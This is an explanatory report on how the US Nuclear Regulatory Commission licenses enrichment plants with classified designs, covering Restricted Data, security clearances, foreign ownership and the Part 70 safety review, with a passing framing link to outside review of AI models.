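# How the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses uranium enrichment plants with classified designs, and what AI review could take from it

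## Why does a civilian regulator license plants whose design is secret?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the independent federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian uses of nuclear material, from power reactors to hospital radiation sources. This includes uranium enrichment plants, which raise the share of the fissile isotope in uranium so that a reactor can use it. Private companies run these plants and sell the output to electricity utilities, but the design of the machines is classified because anyone who could copy them could make material for a nuclear bomb. The NRC therefore has to judge designs that the public may not see, and defend its judgments in public. Its latest licence of this kind, issued on 30 November 2026, is for a laser enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. Outside reviewers of frontier AI models, the most capable systems that AI companies build,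 face a related problem, because the details they need can be the same ones a thief wants.

### Fuel and bombs from the same machine

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, uranium-235 and uranium-238. Uranium-235 splits readily and can sustain a chain reaction, but it makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium, and most commercial reactors need 3% to 5%, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to use a physical difference to separate them.

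A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by mass. The operator feeds uranium hexafluoride gas into a rotor that spins at very high speed inside a vacuum casing. The spin presses the heavier molecules a little harder against the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Two streams leave the machine, one slightly enriched and one slightly depleted. A single pass enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect the machines into a cascade, where each stage sends its enriched stream up to the next stage and its depleted stream back to an earlier one. Many machines run side by side at each stage to carry enough gas. The enriched product leaves at the top of the cascade, and the depleted uranium, known as tails, leaves at the bottom.

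Laser enrichment instead works because each isotope absorbs slightly different wavelengths of light. A precisely tuned laser can excite only the molecules that contain one isotope, and the plant can then separate them from the rest.

The industry measures the effort in separative work units (SWU). An SWU is a measure of how much sorting a plant has done, and it depends on the concentrations of the feed, the product and the tails. For a concentration x, written as a fraction, physicists define a value V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)). It is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the mixture approaches purity in either isotope. Turning F kilograms of feed at concentration f into P kilograms of product at p and T kilograms of tails at t then takes

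SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

If the tails contain 0.3% uranium-235, making one kilogram of 5% reactor fuel requires about 11.4 kilograms of natural uranium and 7.2 SWU. Making one kilogram at 90%, a typical weapon grade, requires about 218 kilograms of natural uranium and 193 SWU. Enriching those 218 kilograms to only 5% would yield 19 kilograms of reactor fuel and take 137 SWU, so for someone who starts with ordinary reactor fuel, about 70% of the work is already done. For someone who starts at 19.75%, the level that some newer reactor designs call for, about 90% is done.

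About one in every 140 atoms of natural uranium is uranium-235. To enrich the uranium to 5%, a plant must remove about 120 of the other atoms. To go from 5% to 90%, it must remove only 19 more.

A cascade that enriches uranium to 5% can also enrich it further if the operator feeds the product through again or connects more stages. The American Centrifuge Plant in Ohio would have a capacity of 3.8 million SWU a year, according to the NRC's *Centrus Energy Corp./American Centrifuge Operating, LLC (formerly USEC Inc.) Gas Centrifuge Enrichment*. That is a moderate size for a fuel plant, since US reactor operators bought 12.7 million SWU in 2025, according to Mercer (2026), *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years*. The same capacity could produce nearly 20 tonnes of weapon material a year, and a bomb takes some tens of kilograms at most.

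Inspectors can watch a licensed plant for that sort of misuse, but they can do nothing about a copy of it in another country. The design is kept secret to prevent such copies. The standard example is A. Q. Khan, who in the 1970s took centrifuge designs from a Dutch subcontractor to Pakistan, where they became the basis of a bomb programme. Laser enrichment adds to the concern. In a 2010 *Nature* article, summarised in the WISE Uranium Project's *Current Issues*, the physicist Francis Slakey and the economist Linda Cohen argued that a laser plant could be too small and efficient for anyone to detect. They wanted Congress to make the NRC weigh that risk before licensing one.

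### Two kinds of classified information

Unlike most American secrets, nuclear secrets mostly do not result from an official's decision to classify information, which matters a good deal for a private company.

The ordinary kind of classified information is National Security Information, which rests on a presidential order. Under the current order, *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), an official with classifying authority must find that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must fall into one of eight listed categories, and the government must own, produce or control it. An official who has significant doubt about the need for secrecy must leave the information unclassified. The official also sets a date or event for release, normally within 10 years and at most 25, with narrow exceptions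 such as key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

Restricted Data is a category of information created by statute. *Security Classification of Information* recounts that in 1946 Congress transferred atomic energy from the Army, which had run the wartime bomb project, to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Congress kept the wartime controls on information and gave the protected material its new name. The Code of Federal Regulations now defines Restricted Data as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons; producing special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and using that material to generate energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or formally removed from the category. Read literally, the energy clause would cover every nuclear power station, but the government released most of that knowledge long ago. It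 still keeps the working details of enrichment machines secret.

Restricted Data differs from information classified under the presidential order in two ways. First, no official has to decide to classify it. Anyone who comes up with new information that fits the definition must treat it as classified until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification has ruled on it. Doubt therefore counts in favour of secrecy, whereas under the presidential order it counts against. Second, the regulations forbid automatic declassification. Instead, the department must review its classification guides at least once every five years and release whatever no longer meets the standard.

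Unlike National Security Information, Restricted Data doesn't have to be owned or controlled by the government, so it doesn't matter who came up with the idea. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) gives the example of a citizen who sketches a bomb design on a napkin. The government could in theory claim the napkin. Likewise, a firm that uses its own money and engineers to design a better enrichment centrifuge has produced Restricted Data.

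The best-documented case is a laser process called Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation (SILEX). Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing it since 1992, and USEC, an American enrichment company, bought rights to it in 1996. In June 2001 the Energy Department announced in the Federal Register (2001) that the Secretary of Energy had classified "certain elements" of the process as privately generated Restricted Data. The notice named the companies but did not identify the classified elements. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 CFR 1045.90* (2018), only the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary can classify private information in this way, and must do so in writing. The department must then publish a notice, which need not contain any details.

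Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), which now holds the rights to SILEX, describes it as the only privately owned technology classified under US law. That is probably too strong. Secrecy News made a similar claim and later corrected it, reporting that the head of the Energy Department's classification office knew of at least one other case, involving a related laser method, and that a former head remembered secret fusion work at a private company, KMS Fusion, in the early 1970s. The Atomic Energy Commission also published a notice in 1972 telling anyone working on isotope separation to report to it once they had demonstrated a process.

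As of 2001, no court had settled whether the constitution allows the government this power over private inventions. The nearest test came in 1979, when the government won a preliminary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine about to print an article on the hydrogen bomb. Others then published the information and the appeal lapsed. The SILEX owners did not contest the decision to classify their technology. The best-known use of the power therefore had the owners' consent, and nobody can be sure whether it would hold up if an owner challenged it.

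Congress has not treated any other field of technology so broadly. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) describes nuclear weapons information as the most notable exception to a classification system that runs almost entirely on executive orders.

### Who decides what is secret, and who decides what is safe

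The Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress broke it up in 1974. The NRC took over regulation. The weapons work, the research and the government's enrichment plants went to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy.

Authority over nuclear secrets went to the Energy Department along with the weapons programme. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the department's officials determine whether nuclear information is Restricted Data, how high to classify it, and when to release it. The NRC writes classification guides jointly with the department for programmes that both oversee. A guide lists in advance which facts about a technology are secret and at what level, so that a trained reviewer at a company can mark a drawing without asking Washington each time. The NRC must also ensure that such reviewers check the documents its licensees generate.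 But its staff cannot declassify any part of a design they review unless the department delegates that power to them.

What the NRC decides is whether a plant may be built and run. Its staff examine the application and set out their findings in a safety evaluation report, they assess the environmental effects, and they check the company's arrangements for protecting both the nuclear material and the secrets. (Who gets a clearance to see the design, and on what terms, is a subject of its own.)

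The Department of Energy knows the secrets, but it is a poor judge of whether the plants are safe because it has a stake in them. At Piketon, Ohio, it leases buildings to the company behind the American Centrifuge Plant, and in November 2022 it gave that company a $150 million contract to produce fuel there. At Paducah, it has agreed to sell GLE the depleted uranium that the laser plant would process. In January 2026, according to the WISE Uranium Project, it announced $2.7 billion in support for domestic enrichment over ten years. The NRC has none of these interests, but its staff must get access to secrets that the department controls.

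### What Congress changed in 1990

For decades hardly anyone needed such a licence, because the government enriched uranium itself. Its plants at Oak Ridge, Portsmouth and Paducah supplied more than 90% of the enriched uranium for the western world's reactors in the 1970s, according to Power Magazine. A private company that wanted to compete would have had to follow the procedure for reactors, which required a permit to build and later a licence to operate.

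In November 1990 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act, through a law mainly about solar, wind and geothermal power. Rathbun (1992), then the NRC's director of congressional affairs, explained the main effect to the Senate: the agency would now license enrichment plants under the provisions for nuclear materials instead of those for "production facilities", the category that also holds plants for making plutonium. One licence would replace two. The new section 193, which stands in the U.S. Code's *42 USC 2243*, lays down the sequence:

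1. The NRC prepares an environmental impact statement, and must have it ready before the licensing hearing ends.
2. It holds a single adjudicatory hearing "on the record", covering construction and operation together, and issues a decision. Only then may it grant the licence.
3. Once the company has built the plant, the NRC inspects it to verify that it matches the licence, and publishes the results. The company needs no further licensing action before it starts up.

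The company must also carry liability insurance and show that money will be available to dismantle the plant. The Price-Anderson Act, the federal law that limits and shares the cost of nuclear accidents, does not cover the company.

"On the record" means that the decision must rest on evidence and argument formally placed before the hearing, which takes place whether or not anybody opposes the plant. Section 193 doesn't explain how to do this when some of the evidence is Restricted Data, so the NRC has had to work that out through its own rules. The single licence also means that nearly everything depends on one hearing. An opponent who misses something in the design before construction has no second licensing hearing at start-up, whereas a reactor under the old two-step procedure needed a separate operating licence.

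Enrichment plants still count as production facilities for export controls and for keeping authority with the federal government, even in states that license most other radioactive materials themselves. A further amendment in 1992 made the NRC the sole licensing authority, as the NRC's *Notice of Receipt of Application for License* (2026) for a new centrifuge plant restates. Section 193 also bans foreign ownership, control or domination, but only for the United States Enrichment Corporation (the former government enrichment business) and its successor. Foreign companies have backed most of the other applications.

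### The plants

Seven projects make up nearly all of the experience with section 193.

- Claiborne, in Louisiana, was a centrifuge plant proposed in 1991 by Louisiana Energy Services, a partnership that included the British-Dutch-German enrichment company Urenco. The partners withdrew the application in 1998, after a Licensing Board, the NRC's panel of administrative judges, had ruled against them.
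- The National Enrichment Facility, at Eunice, New Mexico, is a centrifuge plant from the same company, now in Urenco's hands. It received its licence in 2006, has run since June 2010 under the name Urenco USA, and is the only one of the seven that enriches uranium on a full commercial scale.
- The American Centrifuge Plant, at Piketon, Ohio, belongs to Centrus, formerly USEC. The NRC licensed it in 2007 for about 11,500 centrifuges; in April 2025 the NRC described a working cascade of 16, making 19.75% material for the Energy Department.
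- Eagle Rock, in Idaho, was a centrifuge project of the French company Areva, whose fuel business is now Orano. It got a licence in 2011, and Areva never built it.
- GLE Wilmington, in North Carolina, would have used the SILEX laser process. GE, Hitachi and the Canadian uranium miner Cameco owned the company when the NRC licensed the plant in September 2012. It too remained unbuilt, and the NRC ended the licence at the company's request in January 2021.
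- GLE Paducah, in Kentucky, is the same process under new owners, Silex with 51% and Cameco with 49%. Its licence of 30 November 2026 allows up to 6 million SWU a year. Mercer gives 2030 as the target for production and notes that the owners have yet to make a final investment decision.
- Project IKE, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is a centrifuge plant that Orano, in which the French state holds a majority, applied to build in March 2026. It would enrich uranium to at most 8%, and the application is still under review.

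## Who may hold and see the secret design?

Before a company can keep the secret part of an enrichment application in its own offices, the government has to grant a facility clearance for the place and an access authorization for each person who will see the material. The NRC's own reviewers need access authorizations too. Foreign ownership of the company complicates both kinds of approval.

### Clearing the place

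Part 95 of the NRC's regulations, *Facility Security Clearance and Safeguarding of National Security Information and Restricted Data*, sets the rules for places that hold classified information. It applies to licensees and applicants, and to any contractor or consultant who handles classified material for them. The US classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Part 95 covers only the lower two levels, because licensees may not receive Top Secret information. Anything a private company needs to know to build and run its machines is therefore Secret at most.

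A company applies for clearance by sending the NRC a security plan, a floor plan of the rooms where it will keep classified material, and information about any foreign owners or influence. The NRC reviews the plan, inspects the site, and decides whether foreign interests could gain access to the classified material. It can grant an interim clearance while the investigations continue. It may also accept the site's existing clearance from the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the CIA, which run their own industrial security programmes.

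The company's most senior manager and its security officer, who must be a US citizen on its staff, need clearances at the same level as the site's. Other key managers, including directors, must either get a clearance or be formally excluded. To exclude them, the board passes a resolution that names them and affirms that they will not see classified information or hold a position from which they could damage the company's handling of it.

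Enrichment applicants are supposed to describe in their application how they will protect classified material, but the NRC can let them submit part of this later. In May 2026 Orano asked to send the computer security plan for Project IKE after the rest of its application. According to the NRC's hearing order for the plant, the staff agreed on 20 May, accepted the application for review the next day, and gave Orano until 21 September to submit the plan.

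Much of Part 95 is about locks. When nobody is using a Secret document, staff must keep it in a safe or a locked steel cabinet, with guards, alarms or similar protection outside working hours. They must change or rotate padlocks every year and audit the keys every month. Nobody may make a master key, and lock combinations may not be birthdays or telephone numbers. The NRC first issued these rules in 1980, and they look dated. Centrifuges are too large for cabinets, so the rules also allow closed areas, which are locked spaces where only cleared people with a reason to be there may go unescorted.

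Every classified document carries its classification level at the top and bottom of its pages, along with the name of either the person who classified it or the source that person relied on. National Security Information also carries instructions for its release, but Restricted Data doesn't because it has no release date. No one has to mark which paragraphs of a Restricted Data document are secret, which presumably makes it harder to produce a public version later.

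A company may not put classified information on a computer until the government has approved the system. According to the NRC's *Authorization Process for Classified Licensees*, slides from an October 2021 workshop with the enrichment companies, a single authorizing official makes the decision. This official must be a government employee and formally accepts the risk of letting the system run. Before the official decides, NRC assessors read the company's scan results and plans, interview its staff and check the installed equipment. A full approval usually lasts three years and an interim one about six months.

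Until about that time, the Energy Department had supplied the authorizing official, as well as inspectors and outside experts to check the companies' networks. The NRC took over all of this work except the classification officer's, and the department still supplied that officer. The NRC expected each inspection to take 48 to 160 hours.

Inspectors also check security measures that Part 95 does not require. In a 2008 presentation, NRC staff noted that the Energy Department had long required extra measures at its enrichment sites to keep the technology from spreading. These included exit searches, sweeps for listening devices, shielding against stray electronic signals and an armed response. The NRC's regulations did not include them, and private companies were about to enrich uranium in the United States for the first time. By 2021, inspectors were checking most of the measures because the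 companies had committed to them in their licensing documents.

Other duties come from the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, the government-wide rulebook for companies that hold classified information. Each company must monitor what users do on its classified network, appoint a senior official to run a programme against insider threats, and inspect itself every year. A senior manager must certify the self-inspection to the NRC. In June 2026 the NRC proposed deleting the parts of Part 95 that duplicate the manual and referring companies to the manual instead (*Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026). The proposal is part of a general rewrite of the NRC's rules that President Trump ordered in May 2025.

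A company that suspects someone has stolen classified material or deliberately disclosed it must report this within an hour. It records lesser lapses in a log that it sends to the NRC every month. The NRC can inspect whenever it thinks necessary and can seek fines for violations, and a wilful violation can be a crime. A company that no longer needs classified material loses its clearance. It must then hand over or destroy all the classified material it holds and certify within 30 days that it has none left.

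### Clearing the person

Personal clearances come under Part 25 (*Access Authorization*) of the NRC's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. The employer files the request, with a long questionnaire about the person's life and two sets of fingerprints. Federal investigators then look into the person's background. The employer pays for the investigation, plus a fee of 90.2% of its price for the NRC's own work. If the person already has a comparable clearance from another agency, the NRC may accept it for a flat $95. Anyone granted a clearance must sign a nondisclosure agreement with the United States before seeing classified information, and must report later changes that bear on the clearance, such as a marriage.

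The NRC grants two levels, L and Q.

| | L | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Background investigation | Tier 3 | Tier 5, which is more thorough |
| Confidential Restricted Data | Yes | Yes |
| Secret Restricted Data | No | Yes |
| Secret and Confidential National Security Information | Yes, except intelligence and most communications-security information | Yes |
| Renewal | Every 10 years | Every 5 years |

Only a Q clearance gives access to Secret Restricted Data, which is the important difference for an enrichment plant. An engineer with an L clearance can work with the Confidential parts of a centrifuge design but needs a Q for the Secret parts.

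Neither clearance entitles its holder to see everything at that level. The person must also need the particular information for a task within the NRC's authority, and whoever has the information decides whether they do. A Q holder at the Paducah laser plant is therefore not automatically entitled to see centrifuge drawings in New Mexico. Before someone visits another site to discuss secrets, the person who will disclose them must decide whether the visitor needs to know them, and the host must agree to the visit. Federal inspectors may arrive without notice if they show their credentials.

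The same conditions apply to people outside the company. Every NRC employee goes through the process for an L or Q clearance and may not see classified information until it is complete. Opponents of a licence, their lawyers and their expert witnesses also need clearances to read the classified parts of an application.

Part 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations' rules, *Criteria and Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Restricted Data*, governs who is cleared. It describes the decision as a "comprehensive, common-sense judgment" on all the information, favourable and unfavourable. The version in force in July 2026 listed 13 kinds of damaging information, starting with espionage and sabotage. Later items include habitual heavy drinking, drug use, lying on the questionnaire, illness that impairs judgment, and refusing to answer a congressional committee. The last item covers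 anything else that suggests a person is unreliable or open to pressure.

Once officials have information that reasonably tends to establish one of these, they must recommend against the person unless there is positive evidence of reliability. The NRC then sends the person a letter explaining its doubts in as much detail as security allows. The person can ask for the unclassified documents behind those doubts, and has 20 days to request a hearing and submit a sworn answer to each allegation. Any allegation the person does not specifically deny counts as admitted. At the hearing, the person may bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses, within limits. Appeals go to a panel of three, two of whom must come from outside the security field.

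The commissioners voted on 7 August 2026 to replace the list (Martin, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The new text describes the judgment only in general terms and refers to a national standard, Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which sets the guidelines for clearances across the executive branch. The NRC argued that this would change little because its internal directive on personnel security already followed the national standard. It set the rule to take effect 75 days after publication unless it received significant objections first.

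### The attempt to lower the bar

A Q clearance costs more than an L and takes a deeper investigation, so companies benefit from needing fewer Qs. In August 1998 the NRC proposed to let L holders see most Secret Restricted Data. Its final rule, *Conformance to National Policies For Access to and Protection of Classified Information* (1999), summarises the three comments the NRC received.

The Defense Department supported the change. It had protected Secret Restricted Data like other Secret information for more than 40 years, and it considered the costlier investigations at the Energy Department and the NRC unnecessary. USEC, which employed most of the Q clearance holders at NRC-regulated companies, thought the change could save it hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the Energy Department administered USEC's clearances and did not accept the idea, so the company feared complications from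 two conflicting standards.

The NRC wanted to reserve weapons design information for people with Q clearances and open the rest to people with L clearances, but the marking "Secret Restricted Data" doesn't distinguish a drawing of a warhead from a drawing of a centrifuge. The Energy Department objected that the NRC could not apply the rule without such a distinction, and that people with L clearances might end up reading the country's most sensitive weapons information.

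Neither department, as the NRC quoted them, pointed to an actual leak. The labelling problem is real for an agency that holds both kinds of drawing, but it would probably matter much less at a company that has only enrichment data and so no warhead drawings to mix up with it. The NRC nevertheless dropped the change until the two departments had settled their differences, and an L clearance still does not give access to Secret Restricted Data. Part 95 does still distinguish between kinds of Secret Restricted Data in its rule on guards, who need a Q if their duties give them access to such data on weapons design or certain naval reactor information. The rule doesn't mention Secret Restricted Data on enrichment.

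### Foreign owners

Urenco, Orano and GLE all have foreign parents. US law applies different tests to foreign ownership depending on the company and what it is asking for.

Section 193's outright ban on foreign ownership now covers only Centrus. Other applicants face a more flexible test, under which the NRC must find that granting the licence would not be "inimical to the common defense and security". Under the NRC's order for Project IKE, this test will govern foreign involvement in the project.

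For facility clearances, a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence under Part 95 if a foreign interest has the power to decide its affairs in a way that may expose classified information. The power can be indirect, and it can come from a contract instead of shares. It counts even if nobody has ever used it.

When the government was preparing to sell USEC, both the ban and the clearance test applied to the company. Callan (1997), then the NRC's executive director for operations, explained the staff's plan to the commissioners in *Procedures to Ensure That Certification of Privatized U.S. Enrichment Corporation Meets Requirements*. Callan considered the clearance test more comprehensive than the ban, so the staff would use one set of information for both. The Energy Department would investigate and the NRC would decide. Reviewers would look at foreign shareholdings, including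 those that hide the real owner, non-citizens in management, contracts with foreign entities, foreign sources of money, and any foreign power to choose the managers.

Part 95 now lists what the NRC weighs in a clearance decision:

- the threat from foreign intelligence services
- the risk that technology will leave without permission
- the type and sensitivity of the information
- the extent of the foreign influence
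- the company's record of obeying the relevant laws
- the agreements on security and information exchange between the governments concerned

The company must report significant changes in its ownership, debts or management within 30 days.

A foreign-owned company can still get a licence. Its board can pass a resolution that excludes the owner's representatives from classified information. For companies under stronger foreign control, the government-wide manual provides stricter arrangements, up to having cleared US citizens exercise the foreign owner's votes. GLE got its licence in November 2026 although Australian and Canadian companies own all of it. Orano also has a precedent in Areva's licence for Eagle Rock. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NRC accepted Orano's license application for the Project Ike enrichment facility* (2026) reports that the NRC cited the similarity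 to Eagle Rock when it promised a fast review, with a decision by April 2027. The NRC has since moved the date to June 2027 because Orano asked for more time to answer the agency's questions, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC extends Project Ike review timetable* (2026).

The clearance test is meant to stop foreign owners from taking American secrets. It fits these three companies badly because their technology came from abroad. Urenco developed its centrifuges in Europe, and Orano's parent already enriches uranium in France. Silex Systems invented the laser process in Australia, so the NRC can't withhold from Silex what it already knows about that process.

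The rules also cover new discoveries. If an engineer at Paducah found a better way to tune the laser, the improvement would immediately be Restricted Data. Under Part 95, GLE could release it only to people whom the NRC had cleared or otherwise authorised, so GLE's Australian majority owner would have no automatic right to it.

The NRC noted in its 2008 presentation that international agreements also oblige the United States to protect classified enrichment technology, but it didn't name them. The main one for Urenco is the agreement the United States signed with Britain, Germany and the Netherlands in 1992, when the company was planning its Louisiana plant. The United States and Australia signed an agreement on the SILEX process in 1999.

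Urenco's American staff, like everyone else, need both a clearance and a reason to know a particular detail of the centrifuge design before they may see it, and owning the machines does not exempt anyone. Most cascade operators need to know what flows in and out of the machines and what to do when one fails, and they can learn that without seeing a rotor. The NRC's regulations do not specify whether any engineer at the New Mexico plant needs to know more than that.

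### International inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, can send inspectors to American plants under an agreement with the US government. Under Section 95.36, an inspector with written authorization from the NRC can read National Security Information relevant to the inspection and take away copies marked for release to the IAEA. The authorization does not cover Restricted Data. The company must keep records of the visit for five years.

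The working details of the machines are Restricted Data, so the company may not share them with an IAEA inspector at an American enrichment plant. The inspector still has to establish that nobody is diverting uranium.

### What a classification guide settles in advance

A company reviewer marks a drawing by looking up its topic and level in a classification guide. The reviewer does not judge whether disclosure would do harm, and Part 95 forbids companies from making original decisions of that kind. The company sends doubtful items to an NRC classifier and protects them as classified in the meantime. It reports its classification decisions to the NRC, either one by one or monthly.

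A redacted Department of Energy bulletin, *Change in Classification Guidance for the USEC Inc. American Centrifuge Program*, amended the classification guide for the centrifuge that Centrus now uses. The bulletin covers details as small as the drawings of one support rod and the oil that lubricates the machine. The department blacked out another topic entirely, so outsiders can't tell what that decision was about.

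How someone can dispute a marking depends on which of the two kinds of classified information it covers. Under Part 95, people who hold National Security Information and think its level is wrong are expected to challenge it. They must not be punished for doing so, and they can appeal to an interagency panel. Part 95 provides no such appeal for Restricted Data. A company can ask for that information to be declassified, but the NRC has to take the request to the Energy Department.

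The classification guides can be secret too. The NRC's order for Project IKE names two that will govern every classification question about the plant. One is a 2016 joint guide from the Energy Department and the NRC, which is Secret Restricted Data, so nobody without a Q clearance can read it. The other, from January 2024, covers safeguards and security information and is for official use only.

Both are guides to the SILEX laser process, but Orano's plant would use centrifuges. They presumably cover little about centrifuge parts such as rotors and bearings, and the government has had a separate guide for the American Centrifuge. The order doesn't explain why it uses the SILEX guides. The commissioners approved the order on 7 August 2026, and no public correction seems to have followed.

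Outsiders have little power to correct a mistaken choice of guides. The order leaves classification decisions to NRC and Energy Department officials, and the Licensing Board may not decide them afresh. An opponent whom the Board admits to the case has ten days to ask the commissioners to reconsider the choice, and can do so only if no clear precedent, statute or regulation already settles the point.

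## How do NRC staff review the secret part of an application?

NRC staff have to decide whether an enrichment plant would be safe and whether the company can keep its design secret. Their review of the American Centrifuge Plant shows how they make both decisions. USEC, now Centrus, applied for a licence on 23 August 2004. The staff set out their findings in September 2006 in the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for the American Centrifuge Plant in Piketon, Ohio*, and the NRC issued the licence in 2007.

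The safety review depends only partly on the secret design. In the staff's analysis, the most serious possible accidents at Piketon were a release of uranium hexafluoride and an accidental chain reaction. A reviewer can study much about both accidents without knowing how the centrifuges work.

### From filing to findings

The staff first check that an application contains enough information to review. Orano filed its application for Project IKE on 27 March 2026. According to the NRC's hearing order, the staff asked for more material on 1 May, Orano replied on 8 May, and the staff accepted the application on 21 May. Acceptance starts the detailed review and is not a judgment on whether the plant is safe.

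The staff do the detailed review using NUREG-1520, the standard review plan for plants that process nuclear fuel. For each topic, such as fire safety or emergency planning, it lists what an acceptable application contains. Companies also use it to prepare their applications, and Orano Enrichment USA's *Enrichment Facility License Application* (2026) follows its format. A company may propose another way to meet a regulation, but the staff then have to judge for themselves whether it is good enough.

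When the staff find a gap, they send the company a request for additional information. The company answers in writing and revises its application. In the Piketon review, for example, USEC sent more information on its earthquake analysis in February 2006. By the end of that review, USEC was on revision 18 of the licence application, revision 14 of the safety analysis summary and revision 5 of the security programme. The staff also did some of their own calculations, including one on how often a tornado would strike the site.

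For each topic in turn, the staff's safety evaluation report gives the regulation, the criteria from NUREG-1520, the company's proposal and the staff's conclusion. The staff usually conclude that the proposal matches the criteria "and is, therefore, acceptable". The report looks like unbroken approval because the company had already fixed most of what the staff objected to.

Much of the plant did not yet have a final design. The staff judged the existing designs and USEC's promises to complete the rest according to stated criteria. They made some of these promises licence conditions. USEC could not start a phase of construction until it had the money for that phase, and it had to give 60 days' notice before first withdrawing product enriched above 5% for a customer. It also promised to update its safety analysis summary at least 180 days before bringing in nuclear material.

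The review continues after the NRC grants the licence. The law requires inspectors to verify that the company built the plant as licensed, and they did this in stages for the small cascade that Centrus now runs at Piketon. According to the NRC's *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing*, Centrus expected to be ready to introduce gas from 22 May 2023. The NRC first allowed it to enrich under the limits for material of "low strategic significance". Inspectors came back in August, and in September the NRC authorised the next category up, which covers material more useful for making a bomb.

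### The test the plant must pass

Part 70 of the NRC's regulations contains the safety rules for plants that handle large amounts of enriched uranium. It requires the company to carry out an integrated safety analysis, a systematic study of what could go wrong, how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and which safeguards prevent it or limit the damage. The company sends the NRC a summary, and the staff can inspect the full analysis at the company's offices.

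Section 70.61, which the eCFR's *Performance requirements* reproduces, sorts serious accidents into two groups by the harm they would cause.

| | High consequence | Intermediate consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation dose to a worker | 1 sievert or more | 0.25 sievert or more |
| Radiation dose to someone outside the controlled area | 0.25 sievert or more | 0.05 sievert or more |
| Uranium | Someone outside takes in 30 milligrams or more in soluble form | A day's average release above 5,000 times the NRC's normal concentration limits |
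| Chemical harm to a worker | Could endanger life | Could cause serious, lasting harm |
| Chemical harm to someone outside | Could cause serious, lasting harm | Could cause mild, temporary harm |
| The accident must be | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |

A dose of 1 sievert within a short time can cause radiation sickness. The 30-milligram limit exists because soluble uranium damages the kidneys, so it protects more against chemical poisoning than against radiation. For other chemical exposures, the company proposes numerical limits and NRC staff decide whether to accept them.

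The company must add safeguards until each accident is improbable enough or mild enough to fall below the threshold. Any safeguard needed for this becomes an "item relied on for safety", which the company must keep available and reliable. USEC gave its strictest quality grade to any safeguard that would be the only thing preventing or limiting a high-consequence accident.

A separate rule on accidental chain reactions requires every process to stay below the point at which a chain reaction can sustain itself, by an approved margin, in both normal operation and any credible abnormal condition. The company must rely mainly on preventing such an accident rather than on limiting the damage.

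Section 70.61 doesn't say how rare "highly unlikely" is. The company has to propose a definition. USEC used the same figures as NUREG-1520:

- highly unlikely: less than once in 100,000 years
- unlikely: between once in 100,000 years and once in 10,000 years
- not unlikely: more than once in 10,000 years

These limits apply to each accident separately, and the rule doesn't limit their combined risk. A plant with 100 possible high-consequence accidents, each just under the limit, would meet the rule with a combined risk of about one in 1,000 a year.

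USEC could also leave out accidents that were not credible. These were outside events expected less than once in a million years, deviations that physical laws rule out, and long chains of unlikely human errors that nobody would have a reason to commit. Intent to cause harm does not count as a reason here. Sabotage falls under the security plans, not the safety analysis.

### One accident in numbers

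Uranium hexafluoride is solid at room temperature and expands considerably when it melts. At Piketon, operators would melt the enriched product in 10-ton cylinders inside autoclaves (sealed heating vessels) to sample it and transfer it to the smaller cylinders that customers receive. Heating an overfilled cylinder can burst it. This happened in 1986 at a uranium plant in Gore, Oklahoma, and a worker died.

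The escaping material reacts with moisture in the air to form a soluble uranium compound and hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive and poisonous gas. A full 10-ton cylinder contains about six tonnes of uranium, or 200 million times the 30-milligram threshold. A burst would be a high-consequence accident, so the company would have to make it highly unlikely.

NUREG-1520 describes a simple way to check this, called the index method. Each step in an accident gets a score equal to the exponent of its probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance (10⁻²) scores −2. The reviewer adds up the scores, which is the same as multiplying the probabilities. A total of −5 or lower counts as highly unlikely, −4 as unlikely, and anything above −4 as not unlikely. USEC used its own version, which multiplied the probabilities directly.

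The NRC withholds the real list of safeguards, so the ones below are illustrative. Their scores are the typical values that USEC used and the NRC staff accepted. A procedure that people must follow gets −1, a device that must act gets −2, and a barrier that works just by being there gets −3.

| Step | Score | Running total | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone overfills a cylinder and sends it for heating | −1 (once in 10 years) | −1 | Assumed for this example |
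| The operator who weighs the cylinder misses the error | −1 | −2 | Public value for a procedure |
| The automatic cut-off fails to stop the heating | −2 | −4 | Public value for an active device |
| The autoclave fails to hold the escaping material | −3 | −7 | Public value for a passive barrier |

The reviewer then multiplies a rank for harm by a rank for likelihood, and the result must be 4 or less. For harm, high-consequence accidents rank 3, intermediate ones 2 and low ones 1. For likelihood, "not unlikely" accidents rank 3, "unlikely" ones 2 and "highly unlikely" ones 1. With only the weighing and the automatic cut-off, this high-consequence accident is "unlikely" and the result is 3 × 2 = 6, which fails. With the autoclave as well, it is "highly unlikely" and the result is 3 × 1 = 3, which passes.

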